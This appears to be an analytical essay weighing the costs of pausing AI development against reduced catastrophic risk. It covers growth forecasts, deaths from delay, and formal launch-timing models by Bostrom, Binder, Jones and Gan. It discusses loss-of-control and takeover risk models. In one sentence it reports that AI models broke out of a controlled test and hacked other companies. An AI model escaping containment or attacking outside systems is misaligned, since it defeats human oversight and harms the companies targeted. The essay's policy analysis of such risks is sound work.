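The cost of a one-year delay varies about fiftyfold across the forecasts. The two TFP rows would be higher if they included extra investment. Moll and Imas expect much slower growth than the extreme scenario, but their row is nearly as high because it covers ten years and the scenario covers less than four. If the extreme scenario continued after January 2030, its cost would quickly rise well above theirs.

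If the extra growth is permanent, an economy that starts growing faster a year late will always be about 1% smaller than it would have been without the delay. The loss in dollars grows with the economy.

Clancy, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, values a lasting gap of this kind. He supposes American growth per person rises from 2% to 2.1% for one year and then returns to 2%. The average person is about $90 a year richer from then on. Over 25 working years and 340 million people, that comes to $765 billion. He also assumes gains in life expectancy speed up in proportion, which adds 1.8 days per person, worth another $479 billion. The total is about $1.2 trillion for a tenth of a percentage point, so losing a full percentage point for a year would cost roughly $12 trillion.

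The health part of that sum applies less well to AI than the income part does. Clancy values technological progress in general, and AI could make offices much more productive without improving medicine much, or the other way round.

A permanent gap also requires humanity to last forever. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) shows that the value of moving all progress forward by a year depends on what eventually ends humanity, and the argument applies equally to a delay. Suppose people's quality of life would be 1, 2, 3 and then 4 in the four years before an asteroid hits, a total of 10. A one-year pause changes the sequence to 1, 1, 2, 3, a total of 7. If a technology invented in the fourth year ends humanity instead, the pause delays the end too. The sequence becomes 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, and the total is 11, which is higher than without the pause. A growth forecast doesn't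 help determine which of these cases applies.

### Why 170,000 deaths a day is a ceiling

People who oppose a pause sometimes multiply its length in days by 170,000, the number of people who die every day, as though AI would immediately prevent all of those deaths.

About 12,000 of those people die of injuries, including murders, falls and drownings, which no medicine can prevent entirely. Roughly 5,000 die of tuberculosis or malaria, which doctors already know how to treat. Those patients mostly lack a timely diagnosis, affordable drugs or a working clinic nearby, and a scientific discovery does not automatically provide any of these. Many of the others are very old and have several illnesses. Demographers have estimated that eliminating cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because most of the people saved would soon die of something else.

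The 170,000 is therefore a ceiling on what AI could prevent today, although the ceiling will rise as the world's population ages. A usable estimate needs three numbers:

lives lost = length of the delay × pass-through × deaths prevented per day at full adoption

Pass-through is the share of a delay in AI that becomes a delay in the final benefit. If a 30-day pause has a pass-through of 0.25 and the AI would eventually prevent 17,000 deaths a day, a tenth of the total, the estimate is 30 × 0.25 × 17,000, or 127,500 lives. (The pass-through and the number of deaths prevented are invented.) Multiplying 30 days by all 170,000 daily deaths gives 5.1 million, 40 times as many.

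Even the lower estimate is optimistic about AI. Cancer kills about 27,000 people a day worldwide, so the 17,000 deaths prevented each day would equal more than 60% of cancer deaths.

The formula uses deaths prevented at full adoption. Hospitals adopt new treatments slowly, but this spreads the loss from a delay over several years without making it smaller. Suppose a treatment would prevent 4,000 deaths a day in its first year, 8,000 in its second, 12,000 in its third and 17,000 from then on. If it arrives a year late, it prevents 4,000 fewer deaths a day in each of the first three years and 5,000 fewer in the fourth. Together, these shortfalls equal one year of prevented deaths at the full rate of 17,000 a day.

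### How much of a delay reaches patients?

Long clinical trials push the loss from a delay in AI far into the future, but they don't reduce it. An industry analysis of American drug development from 2011 to 2020 found that getting from first human trial to approval took 10.5 years on average, and that only about 8% of the drugs that entered human trials were approved. If AI designs a drug in March instead of February, and testing takes 10.5 years either way, patients get the drug a month late, so the pass-through is 1.

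Pass-through falls when something else would have held up the treatment anyway. If the hospitals that could test the drug are busy until June, designing it in March instead of February does not delay the treatment, so the pass-through is zero. Pass-through is also low if scientists could have found the same drug with an older model, or if later AI systems speed up the trials enough to make up the lost month. A pass-through of 0.25 could mean that one drug in four arrives a full month late and the other three arrive on time.

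So far, AI has sped up the early stages of drug development, as the history of a drug called rentosertib shows. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a disease that scars the lungs and to design a molecule that acts on that target. The company had a candidate drug in about 18 months, whereas this usually takes several years. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The drug still needed larger trials when these results came out in 2025, roughly six years after the project began.

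One drug cannot show how often AI succeeds. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed the early record of AI-discovered molecules in human trials. Between 80% and 90% passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, a better rate than usual. Only about 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and that rate was about average. The samples were small, but if the pattern has continued, AI has been supplying more and safer candidates without yet solving the main reason drugs fail, which is that they don't work. This lowers the number of deaths AI can prevent, but not the pass-through for the drugs that do work.

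Trial times more directly challenge Amodei's forecast that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. At the average pace, a drug that entered human trials today would reach patients in 2037. Amodei argued in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that very effective treatments get through faster, as the Covid vaccines did.

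The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many patients. But even a perfect drug for preventing dementia would need years of testing, because researchers would have to wait to see who became ill. At the rate AI is improving, finding cures for most major diseases within ten years seems possible. Getting them to most patients in that time seems much less likely, and the number of lives saved depends on when patients receive them.

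When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, 39% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, and 40% said it never would be.

Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. This gives him a personal stake in medical progress, but he still supports a slowdown.

Some benefits of AI need no forecast because researchers have already measured them. In a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. They also did 44% fewer readings. If a screening service that sees 10,000 women a month introduced the software a month late, it would find about 14 fewer cancers in that month.

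That would mean fewer than 14 deaths, because doctors would find most of those cancers later, some still in time to treat them successfully, and a few would never have become dangerous. A pause on training frontier models would not delay this software, though a ban on releasing new medical AI could delay similar products.

### Harms that also arrive later

A delay postpones AI's ordinary harms, such as fraud, wrong medical advice and lost jobs, along with its benefits. Catastrophe is counted separately because it is usually the main reason for the pause.

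Ordinary harms may well arrive sooner than the benefits, because criminals can use a new AI without waiting for clinical trials. Suppose the AI that would prevent 17,000 deaths a day would also cause 2,000 a day through bad advice, accidents and crime. If the pass-through is 0.25 for the benefits and 1 for the harms, a 30-day pause loses 127,500 lives and saves 60,000, for a net loss of 67,500, about half of the original estimate.

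Unemployment is different because it may be temporary. In the extreme scenario, it is 8.1 percentage points higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, or about 14 million more Americans out of work. Nearly one in five cognitive workers has no job, and the others' wages are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. If most of the unemployed eventually find other work, a one-year pause moves the worst years from around 2030 to around 2031 but doesn't prevent them. The pause then helps only if people use the extra year to prepare, for example by setting up retraining or better unemployment insurance. Fraud that continues year after year is more like the benefits, since a one-year delay removes a full year of it.

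The growth forecasts also obscure who gains. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is only 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, and nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Of the $9.9 trillion that a one-year delay would cost, workers as a group would lose less than $0.1 trillion. They would lose much more if a government taxed the gains and shared them out, but a growth forecast alone can't show whether that would happen.

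### Interests and track records

Many of the people who forecast AI's benefits stand to profit from them. Amodei, who has said AI could raise growth to something like 10% to 15% a year, runs a company that would earn much of the money. Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios through the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the same company. The scenarios don't seem promotional, though, since the one with the fastest growth also has the highest unemployment. The scenarios' inputs are also public, so readers who distrust them can substitute their own.

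Banks and consultancies also have services to sell. Cunningham (2025) lists forecasts of extra annual growth of 1.5 percentage points from Goldman Sachs and 0.1 to 0.6 points from McKinsey. But Acemoglu quotes a McKinsey forecast of 3 to 4 points a year. McKinsey's larger figure includes other kinds of automation, while the smaller one covers only generative AI, which produces text and images. Using the larger figure to estimate the cost of pausing language models would exaggerate that cost several times over.

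Moll and Imas suspect some motivated reasoning among AI insiders, but their main explanation is that people who see AI transform their own work may assume the rest of the economy will change just as fast. Economists may make the opposite mistake, since they have spent their careers studying economies that hardly ever grew by more than a few per cent a year. Safety researchers have a similar problem when they forecast how much a pause would reduce the risk, because the pause is supposed to make time for their own work.

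Past forecasts suggest that people underestimate how quickly AI improves. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022. They predicted about 13%, but the actual score was about 50%. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

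Forecasts about the use of AI, by contrast, have sometimes been too high. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and in the Swedish trial the AI worked alongside them. These few examples don't prove a general rule, but they are a reason to use a fairly high number in the formula for what AI will be able to do and a lower one for how fast people will use it.

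Experts disagree mostly about what AI's abilities will do to the economy, so a good record at predicting those abilities would not settle the economic question. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* recommends watching which of the rival assumptions fit real data. Economists can learn little from next year's growth figures about which forecast is right, because the ten years that Acemoglu's forecast covers are far from over, and Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios hardly differ until after 2027.

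## How long a delay do formal models recommend?

The recommended delay in formal models of AI timing ranges from zero to several decades. Some of this variation reflects disagreement about how dangerous AI is, but much of it comes from differences in what the modellers count as a loss and how they represent ordinary death rates.

Bostrom has published the most detailed set of these models. The simplest compares launching a superintelligence today, which would give people 1,400 years of life if it went well, with never launching one, which would give them 40. The two options break even at an extinction risk of about 97%. The 1,400 years is the average lifespan of someone who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year.

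The calculation shows that a permanent ban could deprive people alive today of a lot of expected life, even if superintelligence would probably kill them. But the result depends on success extending people's lives enormously. If it added only 20 years, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 33%.

The calculation doesn't show that launching now is better than launching later. If the risk is 90% today and would be 45% in five years, people should wait, even though 90% is well under the threshold. The calculation also uses only averages. Bostrom notes that the risk could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A government that followed the rule would then have to approve a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people, as long as the other 4% lived for 1,400 years, and very few people would accept that.

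Outcomes other than death and a very long life are also possible. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a higher chance of misalignment tolerable. Critics reply that it might do something worse than kill people, or that whoever controlled it might enslave everyone else, either of which would make launching it less attractive.

### Deriving the best launch date

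In a more useful model, the risk falls while people wait. The yearly death rate is *m₀* = 1/40 (2.5%) before superintelligence and *m₁* = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The chance that a launch today would kill everyone is *p₀*. Safety work removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, so the risk after *t* years is *p₀*e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*) is the equivalent continuous rate.

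1. If the launch happens in year *t*, a person can expect some ordinary years first, and then 1,400 more if they live to see the launch and it succeeds. Their expected remaining years are (1 − e^(−*m₀t*))/*m₀* + e^(−*m₀t*)(1 − *p₀*e^(−*rt*))/*m₁*.
2. Now consider waiting slightly longer when the risk stands at *p*. Measured in full 1,400-year lives, waiting gains *rp* per person per year, because the launch becomes safer.
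3. Waiting also loses *m₀*(1 − *p*), because some people die who would have lived to enjoy a successful launch. Against that loss they get *m₁*, the value of the ordinary time they live through meanwhile.
4. The best moment to launch is when the gain has fallen to the level of the loss, so *rp* = *m₀*(1 − *p*) − *m₁*. Rearranging gives *p* = (*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*), the risk at which people should stop waiting.
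5. Setting *p₀*e^(−*rt*) equal to that risk and solving for *t* gives the best delay:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the best delay is zero. Some results:

| Yearly fall in risk (*g*) | Risk at which to launch | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
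| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best delay is short when safety work is very slow or very fast, and longest when it is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, a year of waiting lowers the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, while the loss from deaths in the meantime is about 1.9%, so waiting isn't worthwhile. If it removes 10% a year, the risk at first falls by about 2.1 points a year, which is just enough to justify a short wait. If it removes 90% a year, the risk falls from 20% to 2% in the first year, and there is soon little left to remove.

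The delays rise steeply at high initial risks. With a risk of 95% and 1% progress, the formula gives 31 years. (Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years for this case, which appears to be a slip.)

Under this formula, someone who thinks that the launch carries a 20% risk and that safety work is going badly should launch now. This result may seem perverse. It follows from the assumption that the only alternatives are a launch at some date and a lifetime of ordinary mortality. If money or better organisation could improve safety research, that person should try to raise *g* before deciding when to launch.

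### Discounting, better lives and caution

Nearly all the benefit of a 1,400-year life is in the far future, where discounting reduces it most. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years of life today, and the 40 ordinary years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much. The break-even risk in the choice between now and never falls from 97% to about 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the 33rd century as much as next year.

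In the timing formula, a discount rate *ρ* changes *m₀* + *r* to *m₀* + *ρ* + *r*, which lengthens the wait. Bostrom then adds two more changes. He makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life now, and he allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. The table adds these one at a time:

| Version of the model | Risk starts at 20%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 50%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 50%, falls 1% a year |
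|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | No delay |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| And life twice as good afterwards | No delay | 6.7 years | No delay |
| And reluctance to gamble | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The recommended delay in the last column goes from zero to 29 years and back to zero, even though the danger and the rate of safety progress stay the same. When safety work is slow, the recommendation depends mostly on how people value distant and better years of life, which nobody can measure very well.

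The prospect of a better life after launch shortens the recommended wait only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and 10% progress, people should delay the launch if the risk is above 34%, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good. If the risk started at 50%, they would wait about three and a half years, because a better future also gives them more reason to make sure they reach it.

Bostrom represents reluctance to gamble by assuming that doubling the length of a life multiplies its value by about 1.67 instead of 2. A person with these preferences would turn down a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. The figure comes from health economics studies about lifespans people can imagine, and it might be quite wrong for lifespans of several centuries.

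### Why "swift to harbor, slow to berth"?

The formula assumes steady safety progress, but Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after AGI is ready, when researchers can also use the system to help them, and to slow as the easier problems run out. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI is ready, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

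In the version of the model that includes the discounting, the better lives and the reluctance to gamble, a risk of 20% when AGI is ready drops to about 14% after 3.6 months and 10.5% after 1.3 years. Another year would remove only half a percentage point, so the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years.

Suppose, though, that AGI is five years away and researchers are lowering the risk by 5% a year in the meantime. If a planner could also choose how quickly AGI arrives, the best plan at an initial risk of 20% would be to reach AGI immediately, then wait 1.3 years with the finished system. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety work is slower on early systems, so waiting before AGI reduces risk less than waiting after it.

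The recommendation to pause briefly depends on guesses about when progress slows. Delays of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur in his results because he assumed that the productive periods end at those points. If the productive period lasted five years, the best pause could be much longer. The idea that a late month is worth more than an early one is plausible, and Amodei's case against a pause in 2023 relied on something similar, but the exact lengths are much weaker evidence.

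A fall in ordinary death rates would also make a longer wait acceptable. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for AGI would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. This supports letting biomedical AI continue during a pause, as Yudkowsky once considered. If it worked, it would save lives and so make the pause less harmful.

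### What if only human survival counts?

Bostrom also cites a simpler model that Damon Binder published in 2021. Binder compared the one-off danger of launching a superintelligence with the yearly chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. The model's aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives and ends up with an aligned superintelligence. Deaths from causes such as cancer do not affect that chance, so they are not counted as a cost of delay.

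The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success equals the yearly background risk of extinction. If that background risk is *λ* and safety progress reduces the AI risk at a yearly rate *r*, people should launch once the AI risk has fallen to *λ*/(*λ* + *r*). With *λ* at 0.1% and safety progress of 10% a year, the threshold is 0.9%. If the AI risk starts at 20%, reaching the threshold takes 29 years. Bostrom's basic model gives a delay of eight months for the same starting risk and rate of safety progress. Nearly all of the difference arises because waiting a year means that 2.5% of people die in Bostrom's model, but means a 0.1% chance of human extinction in the first model.

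This also explains why a government might launch sooner than is good for humanity. If it feared a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war, and cared only about its own survival, it would accept an AI risk of nearly 9%. A new safety technique that lowered the risk from 15% to 8% could even make things worse, because it might persuade that government to launch at once instead of waiting for the risk to fall further.

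*The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, models how long to run AI rather than how long to delay it. As Bostrom summarises the model, a planner chooses when to stop an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

The recommendation depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Suppose the AI raises growth to 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and that a year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in a year. If an extra dollar becomes half as valuable each time income doubles, the planner should run the AI for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of about 33%. If it becomes a quarter as valuable, the planner should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk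 of about 4%. The planner stops because, as people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from further income.

Jones's planner will tolerate much more risk if the AI also lowers death rates, because an extra year of life does not lose its value just because people are rich. An argument for speed based on curing diseases is therefore stronger than one based on economic growth alone, and medical progress and growth need separate forecasts.

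### What is it worth paying to reduce the risk?

Jones has since estimated how much the United States should spend on making AI safer. According to Gilson (2026), he starts from the $10 million that American regulators typically use as the value of a statistical life. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person, about $86,000. Spending 1% of output, or $860 per person, is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by as little as 0.01 percentage points.

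Jones concludes that spending should be at least 1% of GDP, or over $310 billion a year. He also ran 10 million simulations that varied the size of the risk, how soon it might arrive and how well the spending would work. The best level of spending came to slightly more than 8% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the money would have achieved nothing.

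Eight per cent of GDP is about $2.5 trillion, roughly what a one-year delay would cost in Korinek and colleagues' middle growth scenario. So a loss of that size would not by itself rule out a pause. But Jones was estimating what to spend on safety work, and a year's pause might reduce the risk by more or less than $2.5 trillion of research would. Spending would help more if researchers are short of money or computing power, while a pause would help more if they are short of time to study each new model before the next one arrives.

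Gilson reports that Jones points to Covid as a precedent for paying a great deal to avoid deaths. By his estimate, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to slow a disease that killed around 0.3% of those it infected. But Covid was already killing people when governments acted, and voters may be less willing to pay for protection against a danger that many of them doubt.

### When does a month's pause stop helping?

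In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models the stage of AI development that worries many forecasters most. It begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when one can outperform top experts at virtually every mental task. Gan uses figures from an example by the AI Futures Project: at full speed, this stage takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

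The model expresses risk as a hazard rate. A hazard of 0.01 a month means roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe that month, if none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

Some of the danger comes from having a powerful model at all, since it can cause trouble every month that it exists. The rest comes from training stronger ones. A pause stops the second kind of danger but not the first, and gives researchers time to learn things that will make every later model safer. The value of a month's pause is therefore:

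cumulative hazard saved = (share of later hazard that a month's research removes × hazard still ahead) − hazard of the current model during that month

At the start, the full cumulative hazard of 1.386 is still ahead. A month of research reduces it by about 8.6%, or 0.119. Keeping the first model for another month adds only about 0.002, because that model is not very dangerous. A one-month pause at the start would therefore reduce the hazard by 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

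Late in the period, after month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good. Capability rises slowly for a year and then very fast, so most of the danger is in the last three months. At month 15.9, about two thirds of the hazard is still ahead, and a month of research would still reduce the hazard by about 0.08. But the current model is by then so dangerous that keeping it for another month would increase the hazard by about the same amount. If the laboratory put its research computing into safety during the pause, a month's pause would be worth 0.255 at the start and would remain worthwhile until month 16.7. If it put all its computing into serving customers instead, pausing would stop being worthwhile at month 14.8.

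The 0.117 comes mainly from the forecasters' judgment that strict regulation could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan models that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, then sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause lowers the risk to exactly 40%. If safety research achieved nothing, every month of such a pause would only add danger, unless the laboratory used the computing power it had accumulated to move faster afterwards.

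Bostrom thinks a late pause is worth more, while the basic version of Gan's model favors an early one, partly because it assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that everything learned from early AI models applies to later ones. If research instead became three times as productive by the end, and half of the early knowledge went out of date, the best time to begin a 12-month pause would move from month 0 to month 9.2. Starting then would cut the risk only slightly more than starting immediately, by 48 percentage points instead of 45.

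The two models differ more deeply on when AI is dangerous. In Bostrom's model, a finished AGI does no damage until somebody launches it, so researchers can study it safely for as long as they like. In Gan's, the system is dangerous as soon as it exists, and the danger ends when the 18 months are over. In July 2026, models broke out of a controlled test at OpenAI and hacked other companies, which suggests that systems can do harm before anyone launches them. But a laboratory could lower that danger by shutting down its newest model during a pause. Gan's calculation does not include that option, which would probably make a late pause more worthwhile.

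### Do forgone benefits enter Gan's model?

The 0.117 and the date at which a pause stops helping compare only one danger with another. They leave out forgone benefits, such as a new treatment that would have saved a patient who dies during the pause.

Gan does estimate separately what a laboratory's customers would lose. In one plan, the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research for 12 months, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Computing power keeps growing during the delay, so the laboratory can follow the schedule with a smaller share of its chips and use the rest for safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The risk falls to 2%. A plan that begins with 7.5 months of safety research reduces the customers' loss to 4.1% but leaves a risk of 8%.

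The percentages are low because the services would be far more valuable at the end of the five years than at the beginning. Over the first two years, customers lose everything under the first plan and about half under the second. Gan does not convert lost services into an amount of risk, so readers have to decide whether a given loss is worth it. The figures also leave out the chance that a catastrophe would end the services, which makes full speed look better for customers than it is.

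Counting the lives lost to delay would hardly change the value of an early month of pause. Even if AI would prevent every death in the world, which is very optimistic, a month's delay would lead to about 5.2 million deaths. Lowering the risk from 75% to 72% would save an expected 240 million lives. If the risk at full speed were only 1%, the first month of a pause would still save about 6.6 million, more than the 5.2 million lost. This assumes that a month of research removes about 8% of all later danger. If it removed half as much, and the risk were 1%, the delay would lose more lives than it saved.

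Gan mainly asks whether a government can promise both a limit on the danger and a limit on the delay. In the example, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power going into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the total is about 17 months. The time available is 30 months, made up of 18 months at full speed and 12 months of permitted delay. If research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could keep both promises.

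If research were half as productive as expected, a rule that slows development whenever the danger reaches the limit would run far past its deadline, causing a delay of 25 months. If research were a quarter as productive as expected, the delay would be 52 months, and the rule would also raise the total risk by 20 percentage points because dangerous models would stay in use for much longer. A legislator who votes for a cap on risk should therefore also ask for an estimate of the delay under pessimistic assumptions.

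### Changing the lifespans and the death rate

Bostrom's formula is simple enough for anyone to test how much each assumption matters. The table starts from his basic model with a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, and changes one thing at a time:

| Assumption | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic model | 0.7 years |
| People live 10,000 years after a success, not 1,400 | 0.4 years |
| People live 60 years after a success | 10.8 years |
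| People die at today's actual rate until the launch | About 11 years |

The 1,400-year figure is arbitrary, as critics say, but the recommended wait changes little if the true figure is also very large. Raising it to 10,000 years shortens the wait by only about three months. The wait becomes much longer if the benefit is much smaller. If superintelligence cured many diseases but did not stop ageing, and people gained only 20 years of life, they should wait almost 11 years for the risk to come down.

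A less obvious problem is the model's constant death rate of 2.5% a year. This gives people an average of 40 years to live, but it means about 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die in the first year. The actual figure is about 62 million, or 0.76%, because most deaths occur in old age. Most people alive today could therefore wait several years with little risk of dying first. Replacing 2.5% with 0.76% lengthens the best delay from about eight months to about 11 years. That is slightly too long, because today's population will age during the wait, and more of them will die each year.

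This correction weakens the case against a delay of a few years, but it hardly affects the case for a permanent ban, since everybody dies eventually without the technology. It also shows why no single delay suits everyone, since old and sick people, as Bostrom recognises, have much more to lose by waiting.

### Does going faster make AI more dangerous?

In Bostrom's models, risk falls as time passes and as researchers gain access to better systems. Hurrying leaves less time for risk to fall, but it does not create new dangers. In reality, a company that tried to reach AGI in one year instead of five might skip tests, hire people too quickly to vet them and give governments no time to prepare.

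The plan that skips the five years before AGI brings the launch forward by about four and a half years and leaves the risk at launch about one percentage point higher. At today's death rate, about 3.4% of people would die in those four and a half years, so hurrying looks worthwhile. But the gain in expected life would disappear if the rush itself raised the initial risk from 20% to a little over 23%. This calculation ignores discounting and differences in the quality of life. The possibility that rushing adds risk weakens the case for "swift to harbor" much more than the case for "slow to berth."

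In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learned nothing from it, because computing power would build up during the year and the laboratory would then get through the most dangerous stage faster. This result assumes that the danger of training stronger models depends on how far capabilities advance, not on how quickly. If sudden jumps are more dangerous than gradual ones, the extra computing power could make the pause harmful, which is one of the ways Bostrom thinks a pause could backfire.

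### What if a rival won't wait?

Each of these models gives the best plan for someone who can carry it out, but a company with competitors can choose only its own launch date. Suppose it has a six-month lead over a rival and faces a risk of 20%, which falls by half each year. By the formula, it should wait 2.6 years, until the risk is 3.4%. After six months, though, the risk is still 14% and the rival has caught up. If the rival is less careful and would launch at a risk of 30%, the company can reasonably decide that launching first at 14% is safer. The rival may well reason the same way about the company.

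Jones describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory does what seems best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, applies a similar idea to countries. Under standard theory, investors should hold off when a project's outcome is extremely uncertain. The United States and China are instead investing faster, although both acknowledge that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this by modelling the race as a game in which each side tries to move before the other. Gan's model handles competitors more simply, by capping any delay at 12 months, so the rival never responds to what the leader does.

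The long delays in these models are therefore targets for an agreement, not advice to a single company. A company acting alone can usually wait only as long as its lead lasts, and Amodei estimates that American frontier companies lead one another by a few months. If both companies in the example agreed to wait, and each could check that the other was waiting, they could wait the full 2.6 years and launch at a risk of 3.4%.

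## Whose losses from a delay should count?

Formal models of AI timing reach different conclusions partly because they count different losses. Bostrom's basic model counts everyone who dies during the wait. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) counts only humanity's chance of surviving and so recommends waiting much longer.

Bostrom's model uses a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. An impersonal view also counts the welfare of people who might exist.

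### Ten trillion lives a second

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives delay would lose on the impersonal view. Stars are already burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives, so potential lives are lost every year before people settle space. The Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. If each person lived for a century, or about three billion seconds, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If people could live as computer simulations instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

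This looks like an overwhelming case for speed. But Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who want as much well-being in total as possible, should put safety first. A delay loses only the years it lasts, while extinction loses all the years that would have followed. The arithmetic goes like this, if the settled supercluster would last a billion years:

1. With 10²³ lives a century for ten million centuries, the future contains 10³⁰ lives.
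2. A one-year delay loses a billionth of them, or 10²¹.
3. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of them, or 10²⁸.
4. So one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point. If only living people count and AI would prevent every death, the break-even figure is about three quarters of a percentage point, millions of times larger.

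Population size cancels out in step 4, so the result depends on how long the future lasts. If it lasted only 10,000 years, lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of 100 years. Discounting changes the result even more. At 3% a year, and with every settled year equally good, a one-year delay loses about 3% of the future's discounted value, so it would have to lower the risk by up to three percentage points to be justified. Utilitarians usually refuse to discount well-being just because it comes later.

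When Bostrom wrote of "astronomical waste" in 2003, he meant the losses from delay, but writers now usually mean the loss of the whole future, according to *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good).

On the impersonal view, putting safety first can mean moving faster if waiting would add more risk from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, than it would remove from AI.

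A pause that never ended could also forfeit nearly all of humanity's future. If a pause lowered a small risk of extinction by one percentage point but had a 2% chance of becoming permanent, it would probably do more harm than good on the impersonal view. Grace doubts that a stop would be permanent, and compares people who worry about it to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. This doubt is fairly convincing for a pause in one country, which could see others benefiting from AI and change its mind. It is less convincing for a tightly enforced worldwide ban, which, as Bostrom notes, would leave nowhere for development to continue.

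### The same pause, judged twice

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, says in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) that he would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. The table compares the two views on both trade-offs and on a delay that achieves nothing. It assumes that AI would prevent every death.

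| Delay | Fall in risk | Living people who die because of the delay | Living people it saves, on average | Verdict if only the living count | Verdict if possible people count too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 10 points | 62 million | 820 million | Wait | Wait |
| Ten years | 1 point | 620 million | 82 million | Don't wait | Wait |
| Ten years | None | 620 million | None | Don't wait | Don't wait |

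(Barnett puts the deaths in a decade at nearly a billion, which is too high at today's death rate.)

The two views conflict only in the middle row, where people who agree on every fact can still support opposite policies. In that row, the delay leads to 538 million more deaths among people now alive than it prevents. On the impersonal view, it also loses 10²² future lives and saves 10²⁸, so those deaths make almost no difference to the total.

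Both views have consequences that most people would find hard to accept. On the impersonal view, the death of everyone alive can be a negligible part of the total loss. A commenter on Bostrom's 2026 paper pointed out that the person-affecting view would have required any earlier generation to gamble humanity's survival on even a slim chance of immortality.

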